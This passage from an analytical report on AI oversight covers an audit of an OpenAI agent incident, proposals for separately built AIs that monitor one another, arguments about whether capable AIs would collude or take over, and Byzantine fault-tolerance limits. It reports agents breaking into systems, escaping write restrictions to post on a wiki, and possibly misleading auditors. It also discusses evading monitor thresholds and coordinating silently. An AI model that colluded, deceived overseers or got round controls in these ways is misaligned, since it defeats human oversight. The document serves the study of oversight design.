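- They would cover only 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' earlier message boards, which dated from May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.
- They would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.
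- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

The three took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, so they spent six days on site in all. They interviewed nine researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved in the attack.

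The redaction right seems to have had little effect on the report. The investigators stated in it that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The limits on scope probably matter more. The terms excluded the question of whether staff should have stopped the test on 27 June, which is perhaps the most useful question for anyone designing oversight.

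The investigators also had to consider whether OpenAI had given them a fair selection of records. They first received about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To test how complete the collection was, they picked 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

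This is a good check that other auditors could copy. It needs two records of the same events, so that comparing them reveals gaps. Because both records here came from OpenAI, the check was better suited to finding a careless omission than a deliberate one made in both.

Even this investigation could not rely on human readers alone, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the copies they used had misled them.

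They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the period they studied. An audit like this can explain an incident and embarrass a company into making changes, but it comes too late to stop the agents. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which would let them notice problems as they happen. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI may instead use the dismissals as a reason to restrict outside auditors. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation.

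### What a central body does well

A board can halt a whole company, which a reviewer, an auditor or a network of agents normally cannot do. It can also weigh the danger of a model against what would be lost by withholding it, and it has a recognised right to make that choice. The authority of OpenAI's committee rests partly on agreements with public officials. Directors also have legal duties that an AI agent does not have.

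Outsiders can also hold a board to account, as they can the holder of a kill switch. A lawyer was able to ask the committee's chair in court whether it had ever delayed a model. Critics can compare the board's conduct with each of its written commitments, as Not For Private Gain did. The dismissed researchers knew to send their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. If a hundred overseers had shared responsibility, each could have assumed that another would deal with the letter.

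### Which weaknesses more overseers would cure

Central bodies are slow partly because they wait for others to notice problems. More overseers can shorten that wait if they watch the agents directly and can each raise the alarm, but they make matters worse if they become extra links in a reporting chain. If a four-person chain passes on a true warning 66% of the time, two separate chains would get it through about 88% of the time, provided their failures were independent, while one eight-person chain would do so only 43% of the time. Hugging Face could raise the alarm in July because it did not need anyone at OpenAI to pass its warning on.

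A company can also *capture* its overseers, meaning that they come to serve its interests instead of checking its conduct. Adding overseers does not solve this by itself. If one company chooses and pays five auditors, all five have the same reason to be lenient, and so do extra committee members who also sit on the company's board. Additional overseers help if someone else appoints them or if their income does not depend on the contract. The METR and Redwood investigators took no fee, but they still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building.

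Overseers' dependence on what the company tells them is harder to fix. If managers mention a given problem in only 80% of their briefings, a committee, a trust and an auditor that all rely on those briefings will all miss it the other 20% of the time, and adding a fourth body with the same briefings won't help. An overseer that can read the agents' logs directly might catch the omission, and the 100-message check is one way to do this without reading everything.

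Adding overseers would not give them the power to act on a warning. A company could give several bodies the right to halt its work, so that one could step in if another did nothing. But any of them could also halt the work by mistake, and managers would have good reason to resist the arrangement. It seems more practical to let many overseers report directly to one body that can stop the company and must explain its decision. That body would still be a single point of failure, but a manager could no longer hide a problem from it by leaving the problem out of a briefing.

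## Proposals for separately built AIs that watch one another

A company that uses AI systems as overseers has to decide which of them to trust. Several proposals try to avoid that decision by having AIs with different developers, training or jobs check one another, so that people need not rely on any single one. The obvious worry is that the AIs will collude instead.

### Drexler's divided roles

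Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has long made this case. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990. Drexler included it in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, returned to it in 2022, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025).

Drexler argues that even a very large task does not need a single superintelligent AI. In his scheme, AI models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. Humans choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitor budgets, milestones and regulatory compliance, and report to humans. At the payment company, one system might propose a repair to the refund code and another look for faults in the proposal. A third would make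 the repair, and a fourth would then compare the folder with the log.

Any one critic can therefore expose a deception, and humans decide what to do about it. This works only if the critics don't collude. Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder. The last column of the table below applies them to the payment company.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The payment company's agents |
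| --- | --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems | Twenty |
| A plot that survives a defector | A plot that any defector can ruin | One report could expose it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Possibly copies of one model |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | A shared log and shared folders |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | Long tasks, recorded in the log |
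| Common knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge of the situation | The same rules for everyone |

Systems that interact repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, while a model that answers one question and keeps no memory of it can do neither. Drexler would also deny the systems a shared clock, which makes it harder for them to coordinate when they act. He accepts that copies of a model may support each other's lies, so for some purposes designers should treat all the copies as a single source. Designers can also restart a copy many times from the same saved state and vary the situation, which makes some deceptions risky for it.

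Drexler thinks engineers would want most of these conditions anyway. For example, several different systems give better answers than one, and fixed models give more stable answers. His argument was originally about systems that only answer questions, and it is persuasive for them, but less so for agents that work for hours with tools and a memory. In the last four rows of the table, the payment company's agents are probably on the side where collusion is easier.

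A dishonest agent can also use a shared log to see what the others are doing and whether any of them has noticed its misconduct. The company could keep most of the log's benefit by giving the log to overseers from another developer and hiding their reports from the agents.

Restricting communication is also hard. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a June 2026 task in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write anyway and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mostly to help each other with the task.

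### Guardians of equal strength

The early 2026 forum post on power distribution would give AIs more authority than Drexler would. It describes several extremely capable guardian AIs, roughly equal in ability, built by different organisations with different architectures and separate training. Each would audit the others for dangerous behaviour. Significant actions would need the agreement of several guardians, and the others would scrutinise any guardian that deviated from the group. Humans would settle disagreements.

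The author is not confident that any of this would work, but reasons that a catastrophe would require more than half of the guardians to go wrong, hide it from the others and keep coordinating for a long time. More capable guardians would be better at both deceiving and detecting deception. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and the balance could shift quickly if one guardian became more capable than the rest.

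According to the post, no guardian has to be perfectly aligned as long as their failures are "not perfectly correlated", but that condition is too weak. Suppose each of five guardians has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and the scheme fails if at least three are. If the failures are independent, the scheme fails about 0.9% of the time. Now suppose there is an 8% chance of a flaw that makes all five misaligned, perhaps from shared training data, and that independent failures bring each guardian's total to 10%. The failures are still not perfectly correlated, but the scheme fails about 8% of the time, which is hardly better than relying on one guardian. Using different developers and architectures helps only if it removes most of the shared flaws, and how many it removes has to be measured.

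### A market with human overseers

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade skills. People might not notice when the network as a whole became an AGI. The researchers propose that such agents trade in an enclosed market, with controlled connections to the outside world and rules that penalize misconduct.

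Automated monitors in this market look for suspicious patterns in the agents' dealings, such as supposedly independent agents colluding to fix prices. AI judges decide whether work meets its contract. Above them, several independent human bodies can investigate and intervene.

A circuit breaker responds automatically if transactions suddenly speed up or one group of agents takes too much computing power. It slows the agents involved or makes their transactions more costly. In a serious case, it can pause all non-essential activity until someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. An agent must also deposit a bond to take on high-stakes work, and it loses the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

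The size of the bond needed to deter misconduct depends on how often overseers catch it. Suppose an agent would gain $10,000 from misconduct if it went undetected, but would lose both the gain and the bond if caught. If overseers catch 60% of misconduct, any bond above about $6,700 makes honesty more profitable on average. If they catch only 10%, the bond has to exceed $90,000. Bonds can therefore make up for poor detection only if they are very large, and they won't deter an agent that wants something other than money.

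Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the exact triggers secret, because an agent that knows a threshold can stay just below it. A shared reference should therefore leave some details out. It can include the rule against deleting tests, but not which deletions the monitors will check.

They argue that the framework would be robust if the failures of its layers were largely uncorrelated. It also needs human overseers whom the agents cannot manipulate or overwhelm, and a central body that keeps the register of agents' identities and enforces the rules. If powerful people or the agents themselves took over that body, they could disable the safeguards or use them against others. The market spreads the watching among many overseers, but enforcement still depends on a central point, and many of the market's parts are not yet fully developed.

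### The comparison with separation of powers

Drexler's division of roles resembles the constitutional government on which the forum post models its guardians. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* makes the comparison directly, predicting that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution, according to *Cooperation with and between AGI’s* (2022), a response to the book.

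Written rules are only part of what makes those checks work among humans. A judge can rule against a president partly because the president cannot easily dismiss the judge. Members of a legislature usually gain by defending its powers. A leader who ignores the courts and the legislature still needs thousands of soldiers and officials to follow orders, and some of them may refuse. The public can back up all of these checks by voting, protesting or refusing to cooperate.

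Developers can have one company build the agent and another build the overseer, so that the agent cannot simply replace the overseer. They can also reward a critic for finding faults, much as an opposition party benefits from exposing a government's mistakes. But training a critic this way does not guarantee that it will report faults when it has something to gain by keeping quiet.

The need for many willing people is much harder to reproduce. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to them, and would then need no human supporters. An AI that can run thousands of copies of itself would not need human supporters either. Soldiers can each decide separately to disobey, but the copies may in effect make a single decision.

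Humans also find it hard to coordinate. An Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argued that law is valuable partly because people can process only limited information, are prone to bias, and struggle to coordinate on a large scale. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can communicate at very high bandwidth and may be copies of one model, which helps them coordinate. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs might even merge their minds or build a joint successor to represent their combined goals, which a president and a supreme court cannot do.

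The comparison with human institutions is a good argument for giving AIs separate origins and jobs. It is a weaker argument for expecting them to act as rivals, because rivalry between human institutions depends on interests and limitations that AIs may not have.

### Would capable AIs collude?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare mutual monitoring to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. At first the sociopaths fight one another, which suits the children. The children also reward anyone who informs on a plot with treasure from a chest. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

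They add that AIs would be most tempted to collude when humans most needed their help. If people asked misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, the AIs would lose their last chance to take control if they succeeded, so they would have a strong reason to look for a way to act together first. The two authors note that separately trained models can already exchange secret messages. They also ask what people would do after catching an AI that cheats, since a warning is of little use without a plan for responding.

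Different goals would not necessarily stop the AIs from colluding. Suppose two AIs have incompatible goals, and each values controlling the future at 1 and everything else at 0. If they stay loyal to humans, who later switch both off, each gets 0. If they take over together and toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. They have a reason to refuse only if each dislikes the other's victory as much as it would like its own. Winning is then worth 1, losing −1 and being switched off 0, so the coin toss is also worth 0.

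Whether an AI would join a plot depends on the plot's chance of success as well as the value of success. Suppose any one of twenty AIs can expose a plot and collect a reward. If each of the other nineteen stays silent with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the plot survives with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. An AI then benefits from joining only if it values success at more than about seven times the reward. Such calculations favour Drexler, because each additional independent system makes a plot less likely to survive. But if success is worth a thousand times the reward, reporting is the better choice only when there are at least 66 other systems.

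The calculation changes more if the AIs think alike. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all of them reason the same way and decide to collude. The plot then succeeds at least half the time, however many AIs there are, so joining is worthwhile for any AI that values success at more than twice the reward. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* outlines a reason to expect AIs to think alike, although it treats this argument as unnecessary to its case. The argument is that reasoners become more alike as they improve, because poor reasoners each make their own mistakes. If so, differences in training may matter less as AIs become more capable.

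Drexler replies mostly that the burden of proof lies with his critics. He claims only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, so an example of one arrangement that would collude does not refute him. His critics would have to show that practically every arrangement fails, and in 2022 he complained that he had still not seen an explicit argument for this. He also claims that collusion is fragile even among superintelligent systems, under conditions that designers can easily create, and denies that he assumes the systems have limited intelligence.

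One objection to Drexler's argument is that authoritarian rulers often purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel can gather support more easily in a large group. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that designers can make AIs far more different from each other than courtiers are. Also, a coup can succeed with a large enough minority, while hiding misconduct from a supervisor may require everyone's silence. The forum post's guardians are closer to the coup case, since three bad guardians out of five would be enough.

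Drexler also proposes a way to deal with AIs that might become too strong to contain. He would use them early, on limited tasks such as engineering design and simulated attacks, to help build defences before stronger systems arrive. Those defences would then limit the effect of whatever the stronger systems planned. This relies on the large assumption that defence is easier than attack for someone who prepares first.

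The two sides largely have different kinds of AI in mind. Drexler describes systems that perform bounded tasks, receive only the information their designers give them and may have no lasting goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with AIs that have goals of their own, understand their situation and can think beyond the next task. If developers build the first kind, Drexler seems right that collusion is avoidable. But companies want agents that remember, communicate and work for days, and those qualities make a system more like the second kind. Even if a safe arrangement is shown to be possible, a company would still need a way to check whether it had built one.

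Neither side's argument settles how today's models behave, because these models are far from capable of seizing control. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI reviewers report other AIs or protect them.

### Silent coordination and disputes nobody can judge

The forum post concedes that guardians might coordinate without communicating, by reacting to the same prices, policies or predictable human habits. If the supervisor at the payment company complains whenever a security check delays the work, two agents from different developers might both learn to skip the check, and neither would have a reason to report the other. Blocking messages between them would not prevent this. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market.

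Another difficulty is that humans would have to settle disputes between guardians. One might say that another is planning something dangerous, and the accused might reply that the accuser wants to cripple a rival. The more capable system may be better at selecting evidence or overwhelming the judges with detail. A shared record helps when the question is whether a test was in the folder on Tuesday, because a person can check. It helps much less in predicting what a guardian will do next year.

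Drexler suggests favouring plans that come with clear explanations and stand up to scrutiny. He would still allow the models that draft and test the plans to communicate in ways that humans may not understand, because ordinary language is too limited for some design work. This is in some tension with his wish to restrict communication, since models can collude more easily through messages that no human can read.

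### Letting AIs shut down other AIs

The last concern in the post is about guardians that can shut each other down. If five guardians each judge the other four once a day, they make twenty judgments a day. If each judgment has a 1% chance of wrongly condemning a guardian, and any one guardian can order a shutdown, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown on a given day is 18%. Requiring three of the other four to agree would reduce this to about one mistaken shutdown in 50,000 days, if their errors were independent. But a misaligned guardian would then need only two allies to prevent its shutdown.

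The rule also affects how guardians behave before anyone has done anything wrong. A guardian that expects a rival to shut it down has a reason to strike first, even if both would have preferred peace. Drexler avoids most of this problem by having the overseeing systems report to humans. Human review takes time, however, and Tomašev and colleagues think that some automated systems may need the power to stop agents because people react too slowly. They would pair this power with a safe way to resume an agent's work if the interruption was a mistake, so that mistakes do much less harm and an honest agent has less to fear.

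### The nightwatchman

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, proposes using AIs as guards in the settlement of other stars. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules. The rules would protect property and forbid destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Delaney and Taylor propose putting a guard on each probe because light takes years to travel between neighbouring stars and millions of years between many galaxies, so no central government could punish a crime in time. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that does little more than protect people's rights and enforce contracts.

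The proposal amounts to single-point oversight repeated in every star system, because the watchman in each system would be stronger than everything else there. Each watchman would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the watchman aboard. Nothing in the colony could overrule it, although it would accept changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for example through a vote.

Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that if all the watchmen were identical, one bug would affect every colony. They consider using several designs, but each added design raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If every design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance that every colony has a flawed watchman. With ten independent designs, that outcome is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to almost 10%. Ten designs are therefore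 more dangerous than one if a single rogue colony could destroy everything within its reach.

This is the reverse of the earlier arithmetic for independent overseers. Any one of those five could catch what the others missed because they all watched the same agents, but each watchman is alone in its own territory, so none can make up for another's failure. Delaney and Taylor say they would probably oppose the idea without a strong guarantee that the watchmen would enforce only the agreed rules.

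A separate proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would put one such AI in charge of keeping the peace on Earth. Its author developed it while visiting Forethought and says Forethought does not endorse it. The author mostly assumes that developers already know how to align AIs. The basic version concentrates the guarding even more than the space version does, but two variants divide the guarding.

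In one variant, an American watchman and a Chinese watchman each oversee the other's side. This leaves open what happens when they disagree over an invasion of Taiwan. In the other variant, one system decides how to keep the peace, another checks that the action is within the watchman's authority, and a third carries it out. This second variant separates the jobs, as Drexler recommends, but doesn't necessarily use separate base models.

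## How many honest members a group needs

Any scheme in which AIs watch one another fails if too many of the watchers are faulty. Computer scientists worked out the limit around 1980, while thinking about systems such as missile defences, in which several computers do the same calculation and compare results. A computer that stops is fairly easy to deal with, but one that sends different answers to different computers is much harder, because the healthy computers may then act on different information.

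### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the difficulty with a story about several generals who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. They must all attack or all retreat, but some are traitors, who may tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". Engineers now use *Byzantine fault* for any fault in which a component can behave arbitrarily, including by lying deliberately.

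Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a commander who sends an order to the other generals, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. If the generals can meet these conditions, each can take a turn as commander to announce their own opinion. Every loyal general then has the same list of opinions and can take the majority view.

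If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones cannot be sure of acting together. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 says that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must obey the order to attack. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who heard "retreat" must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

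With four generals, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so the majority is "attack" whatever the traitor claims. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard. They then all have the same three versions, perhaps two attacks and a retreat, and so make the same decision.

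In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f liars. Six members cannot cope with two liars because three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If six members could, three generals could each play the part of two of them, and a single traitor would control only two of the six parts, so the three generals could cope with the traitor. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not lower the requirement.

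The original method can require many messages. With f liars, it takes f + 1 rounds. A group of seven with two liars may need up to 120 messages, and a group of twenty with six liars up to about 254 million. Later methods need far fewer messages.

### Signed messages and plain facts

Much of the trouble comes from traitors misreporting what others said, and unforgeable signatures prevent this. If the commander sends contradictory signed orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, recognise the commander as a traitor and follow an agreed default, such as retreat. With signatures, the loyal lieutenants can agree on an order however many traitors there are.

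But a signature proves only who made a statement, not that it is true. When members vote on their own observations, honest members still need to outnumber liars, and the required margin depends on how reliably messages arrive on time. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) summarises the known limits. If message delays have a fixed bound, a group can tolerate Byzantine faults in just under half its members. If delays may be long at first but eventually become bounded, the limit is just under a third. AI agents can take minutes or hours over a task, so a group of them should probably plan for the lower limit.

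Signatures also require a trusted setup, such as a reliable way to distribute keys. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Hirt and Riser note in *Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Minority* that without one, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. The payment company could issue keys to its twenty agents itself, but whoever issued them would be a single point of failure.

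Checking a plain fact is easier than reaching agreement. Suppose the supervisor asks whether the refund test was in the folder on Tuesday morning. If at most f agents lie, any f + 1 agents who give the same answer must include at least one honest agent. With at least 2f + 1 agents, the supervisor can count on f + 1 true answers, so five agents are enough to cope with two liars. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) uses this counting rule to protect data stored on several servers.

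The group must be larger if honest agents may be slow or out of date. If f agents might never reply, the supervisor can wait for only n − f answers, and f of those may still be lies. Getting f + 1 honest answers then takes 3f + 1 agents. If the record keeps changing and some honest agents have seen only an old version, the number rises to 4f + 1.

| Task | Members needed | With two liars |
| --- | --- | --- |
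| Answer a plain question that every honest member can answer promptly | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Answer it when some members may not reply | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Agree among themselves with unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Report the latest version of a changing record, with unreliable delays | 4f + 1 | 9 |
| Do the same with signed and dated records | 3f + 1 | 7 |

### Members that fail together

These formulas treat every combination of f faulty members as equally possible. Malkhi and Reiter replace the number f with a list of *fail-prone sets*. Each set contains members that might all be faulty at once, perhaps because they run the same software or are in the same building. The designer assumes that, at any time, a single set on the list contains all the faulty members.

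A group can reach Byzantine agreement only if no three of its fail-prone sets (sets of members that might fail together) include every member between them. The rule that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faults is the special case in which any f members might fail. For example, if seven agents are unrelated and any two might fail, the fail-prone sets are all the possible pairs. Three pairs include at most six agents, so the group can tolerate two faults.

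Now suppose five of the seven agents are copies of one base model. A flaw in that model could affect all five, more than the two faults the group seemed able to tolerate. The five therefore form one fail-prone set, and each of the other two agents forms its own. These three sets cover the whole group, so agreement is no longer guaranteed. If the flaw did affect all five copies, they would outvote the other two. They could also defeat the rule for plain facts, under which the supervisor accepts any answer that three agents give, by all giving the same false answer.

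Malkhi and Reiter propose counting each cluster as one member. The seven agents then count as three, which is too few to tolerate any fault. The company would need at least four base models and would have to give each model, rather than each agent, one vote. If seventeen of its twenty agents were copies of one model and the other three came from three other models, voting by model could tolerate a flaw in any one of the four. Voting by agent would let the seventeen copies decide every outcome. The copies would still be useful for looking in more places.

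Using four developers may not produce four independent members, since separately trained models also tend to make some of the same mistakes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) lists prompts, sources of information, tools and providers as other weaknesses that agents can share. If seven different models read the log through the same faulty tool, all seven belong in one fail-prone set. The paper recommends measuring how often agents approve the same wrong action.

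### The number of faults is an assumption

Someone has to choose f, or list the fail-prone sets, before the group starts work. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) object that any number of machines can fail, so no group is ever completely safe. They prefer to calculate the probability that a group keeps working, which is 99.997% for seven machines that each have a 1% chance of a Byzantine fault.

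The table below extends the calculation to higher fault rates, which may be more realistic for misaligned AI. It gives the chance that a group has more faults than it can tolerate, assuming faults are independent.

| Members | Faults tolerated | 1% fault rate | 10% fault rate | 40% fault rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06% | 5.2% | 52% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.6% | 58% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 1.3% | 62% |

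Larger groups are much safer than smaller ones at a 1% fault rate but only a little safer at 10%. At 40% they are less safe, because on average more than a third of the members are faulty. If five of the seven members share a flaw that has a 1% chance of occurring, the group fails at least 1% of the time, about 300 times as often as it would if faults were independent.

Frank and colleagues also found a useful option that is overlooked in the standard theory. Adding a fifth member to a group of four does not increase the number of faults it can tolerate, but a decision then needs four approvals instead of three. They calculated that this makes contradictory decisions 42 to 60 times rarer, while the group gets stuck about 1.7 times as often. That seems a good trade for deciding whether to release new code, but a poor one for deciding whether to stop an agent that is causing damage.

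Operators of large data centres have detailed records of how often their machines fail. Nobody has comparable records for misalignment, and its rate may change. Frank and colleagues note that faults cluster around software updates, and an update to a base model would change all its copies at once. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that faults can also spread between agents, so a safe value of f may become too low within days.

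### Designing a process so that several agents can prevent harm

Byzantine agreement ensures that honest members act together, but it does not ensure that any one of them can prevent harm. Suppose three agents vote by majority on a harmful payment and all three approve it. None of them could have stopped it alone, because the other two votes were enough. Peer k-oversight requires that, for any harmful outcome, at least k agents each had a way to prevent it, so this vote does not achieve even 1-oversight.

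If the payment had needed all three approvals, any one agent could have stopped it, which is 3-oversight. But one faulty agent could then block every payment. Byzantine thresholds limit what a faulty minority can block, while k-oversight makes it easier for individual agents to block actions. Designers therefore have to decide, for each kind of action, whether wrongly approving it or wrongly blocking it is the greater danger.

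In Mohsen and Naumov's example of six factories, a lake's fish die only if all four factories on its shore discharge into it. Two of those four are among the first three factories to discharge, and the other two are among the last three. An agent that controls the first three can put one load in each lake. The last three can then add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake gets four. An agent that controls the last three can protect the fish in the same way, so two agents are enough for 2-oversight.

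A different division achieves 3-oversight. One agent keeps the first three factories, and three other agents each control one of the last three. The fish can die only if two of the first three factories use the same lake and both of the remaining factories on its shore then use it too. The first agent could have spread its waste across different lakes, and either of the two later agents could have refused to use that lake, so three agents could each have prevented the disaster.

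The proof that k agents are enough for k-oversight, whenever k-oversight is possible at all, uses a safety margin, which is the number of bad decisions separating a situation from unavoidable harm. The margin is 3 at the start of the six-factory example. A single decision can reduce the margin by at most one, and whoever is deciding always has an option that does not reduce it. A process that starts with a margin of k can therefore reach harm only by passing through every value from k down to 0.

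If one agent makes every decision that arises when the margin is k, another makes every decision when it is k − 1, and so on, then the harm happens only if every agent makes a bad decision. Each agent could therefore have prevented it. In the factory example, three agents are enough for 3-oversight if control of the fifth factory depends on where the earlier waste went. The starting margin there is 3, and no division of the decisions can achieve more than the starting margin, so 4-oversight is impossible.

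Mohsen and Naumov's algorithm finds the margin by working backwards from harmful outcomes. It gives 0 to those outcomes and to every situation in which harm is already unavoidable. It then gives 1 to situations in which one decision could lead to a 0, and to those in which every option leads to a situation it has already numbered. It repeats this for higher numbers. If the starting situation gets at least k, then k-oversight is possible and the numbers can be used to divide control.

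The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of situations. But that number can be enormous. Six two-way decisions have 64 possible outcomes, and thirty have more than a billion. An agent writing software makes far more decisions than that, so the method is probably more useful for a short approval process than for everything an agent does.

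For example, if one agent at the payment company can both edit the refund code and release it, the margin may be only 1, and adding nineteen agents elsewhere does not help. Requiring another agent's approval before release raises the margin to 2.

### How well the theories fit AI agents

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating misbehaving AI systems as Byzantine members of a group. The attraction is that the theory allows faulty members to do anything, so nobody has to predict how a misaligned agent would behave. But the theory also makes demands on the honest members, and AI agents may not meet them.

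Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting makes computers reliable only if all the working ones produce the same output from the same input. They do not try to define a bad plan, but they argue that a few traitors can change a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice can be called bad.

That is reasonable for choosing between two sound battle plans, but less so for judging conduct. Suppose five honest agents and two liars vote on whether deleting a test broke the rules. If three honest agents call it misconduct and two disagree, the liars can side with the two and reverse the verdict, four to three. The deletion may still have been serious misconduct that the two honest agents misjudged.

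Honest agents can also all be wrong at once. In an example from He and Yu, several AI systems review a request to let a software account change a live service that it could previously only read. Every reviewer receives the same evidence, follows the voting procedure and signs its answer, but they approve a change that breaks a security boundary. No reviewer lied, so f is zero even though the decision is wrong.

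To prevent a harmful action from passing, a group must require more approvals than it has liars and mistaken honest members combined. A group of seven that tolerates two liars normally requires five approvals, so two liars and three mistaken members can pass a harmful action. Requiring six approvals would stop them, but the two liars could then block a good action by withholding their approval, since there are only five honest members.

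Groups of AI agents may fail to reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number that one of them had started with. All the agents were honest, and none had a reason to prefer any particular number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and larger groups did worse. The success rate of the better of the two models tested fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when it was told that liars might be present. When Berdoz and colleagues added liars, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

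Ordinary code can prevent many of these failures to agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave fifteen honest agents a similar task and added liars. With four liars, well within the classical limit, the agents agreed in 0% to 50% of runs, depending on the model's randomness setting. When a program discarded the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, they agreed in 90% to 100% of runs. The filter also worked when it was set for six liars and there were fewer, so designers may need only an upper limit on the number of liars, f.

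Both experiments used small models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Anand and Pappas also ran only ten trials for each of these settings, and their liars pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that classical guarantees do not apply to such agents at all. A company can leave the counting to a program and use agents only for their judgments. The filter is harder to apply to those judgments, though, because a verdict of "allowed" or "forbidden" has no extreme values to discard.

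A different weakness of peer k-oversight is that an agent that could prevent harm may not notice the danger or act on it. In Mohsen and Naumov's model, an agent's strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far, but a real agent may see only part of it. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, no OpenAI agent alerted a human. If three agents can each stop a harmful action, but each independently has a 30% chance of noticing it and acting, the harm happens about 34% of the time (0.7³).

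## Separately written programs and separately trained models that fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of several overseers gives the chance that they all miss the same case only if their misses are independent. Software engineers relied on the same assumption in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write programs for the same job and combined the outputs by vote. Their experiments and mathematics apply almost unchanged to AI systems that check one another, and researchers have since found similar patterns in the errors of language models.

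### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority result. Designers hope that people who work apart will make different mistakes, so that the other versions will outvote one that goes wrong. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Two more controlled railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, where the lights turned red if the programs' outputs differed. Some advocates argued that engineers could spend less on testing each version, and someone suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

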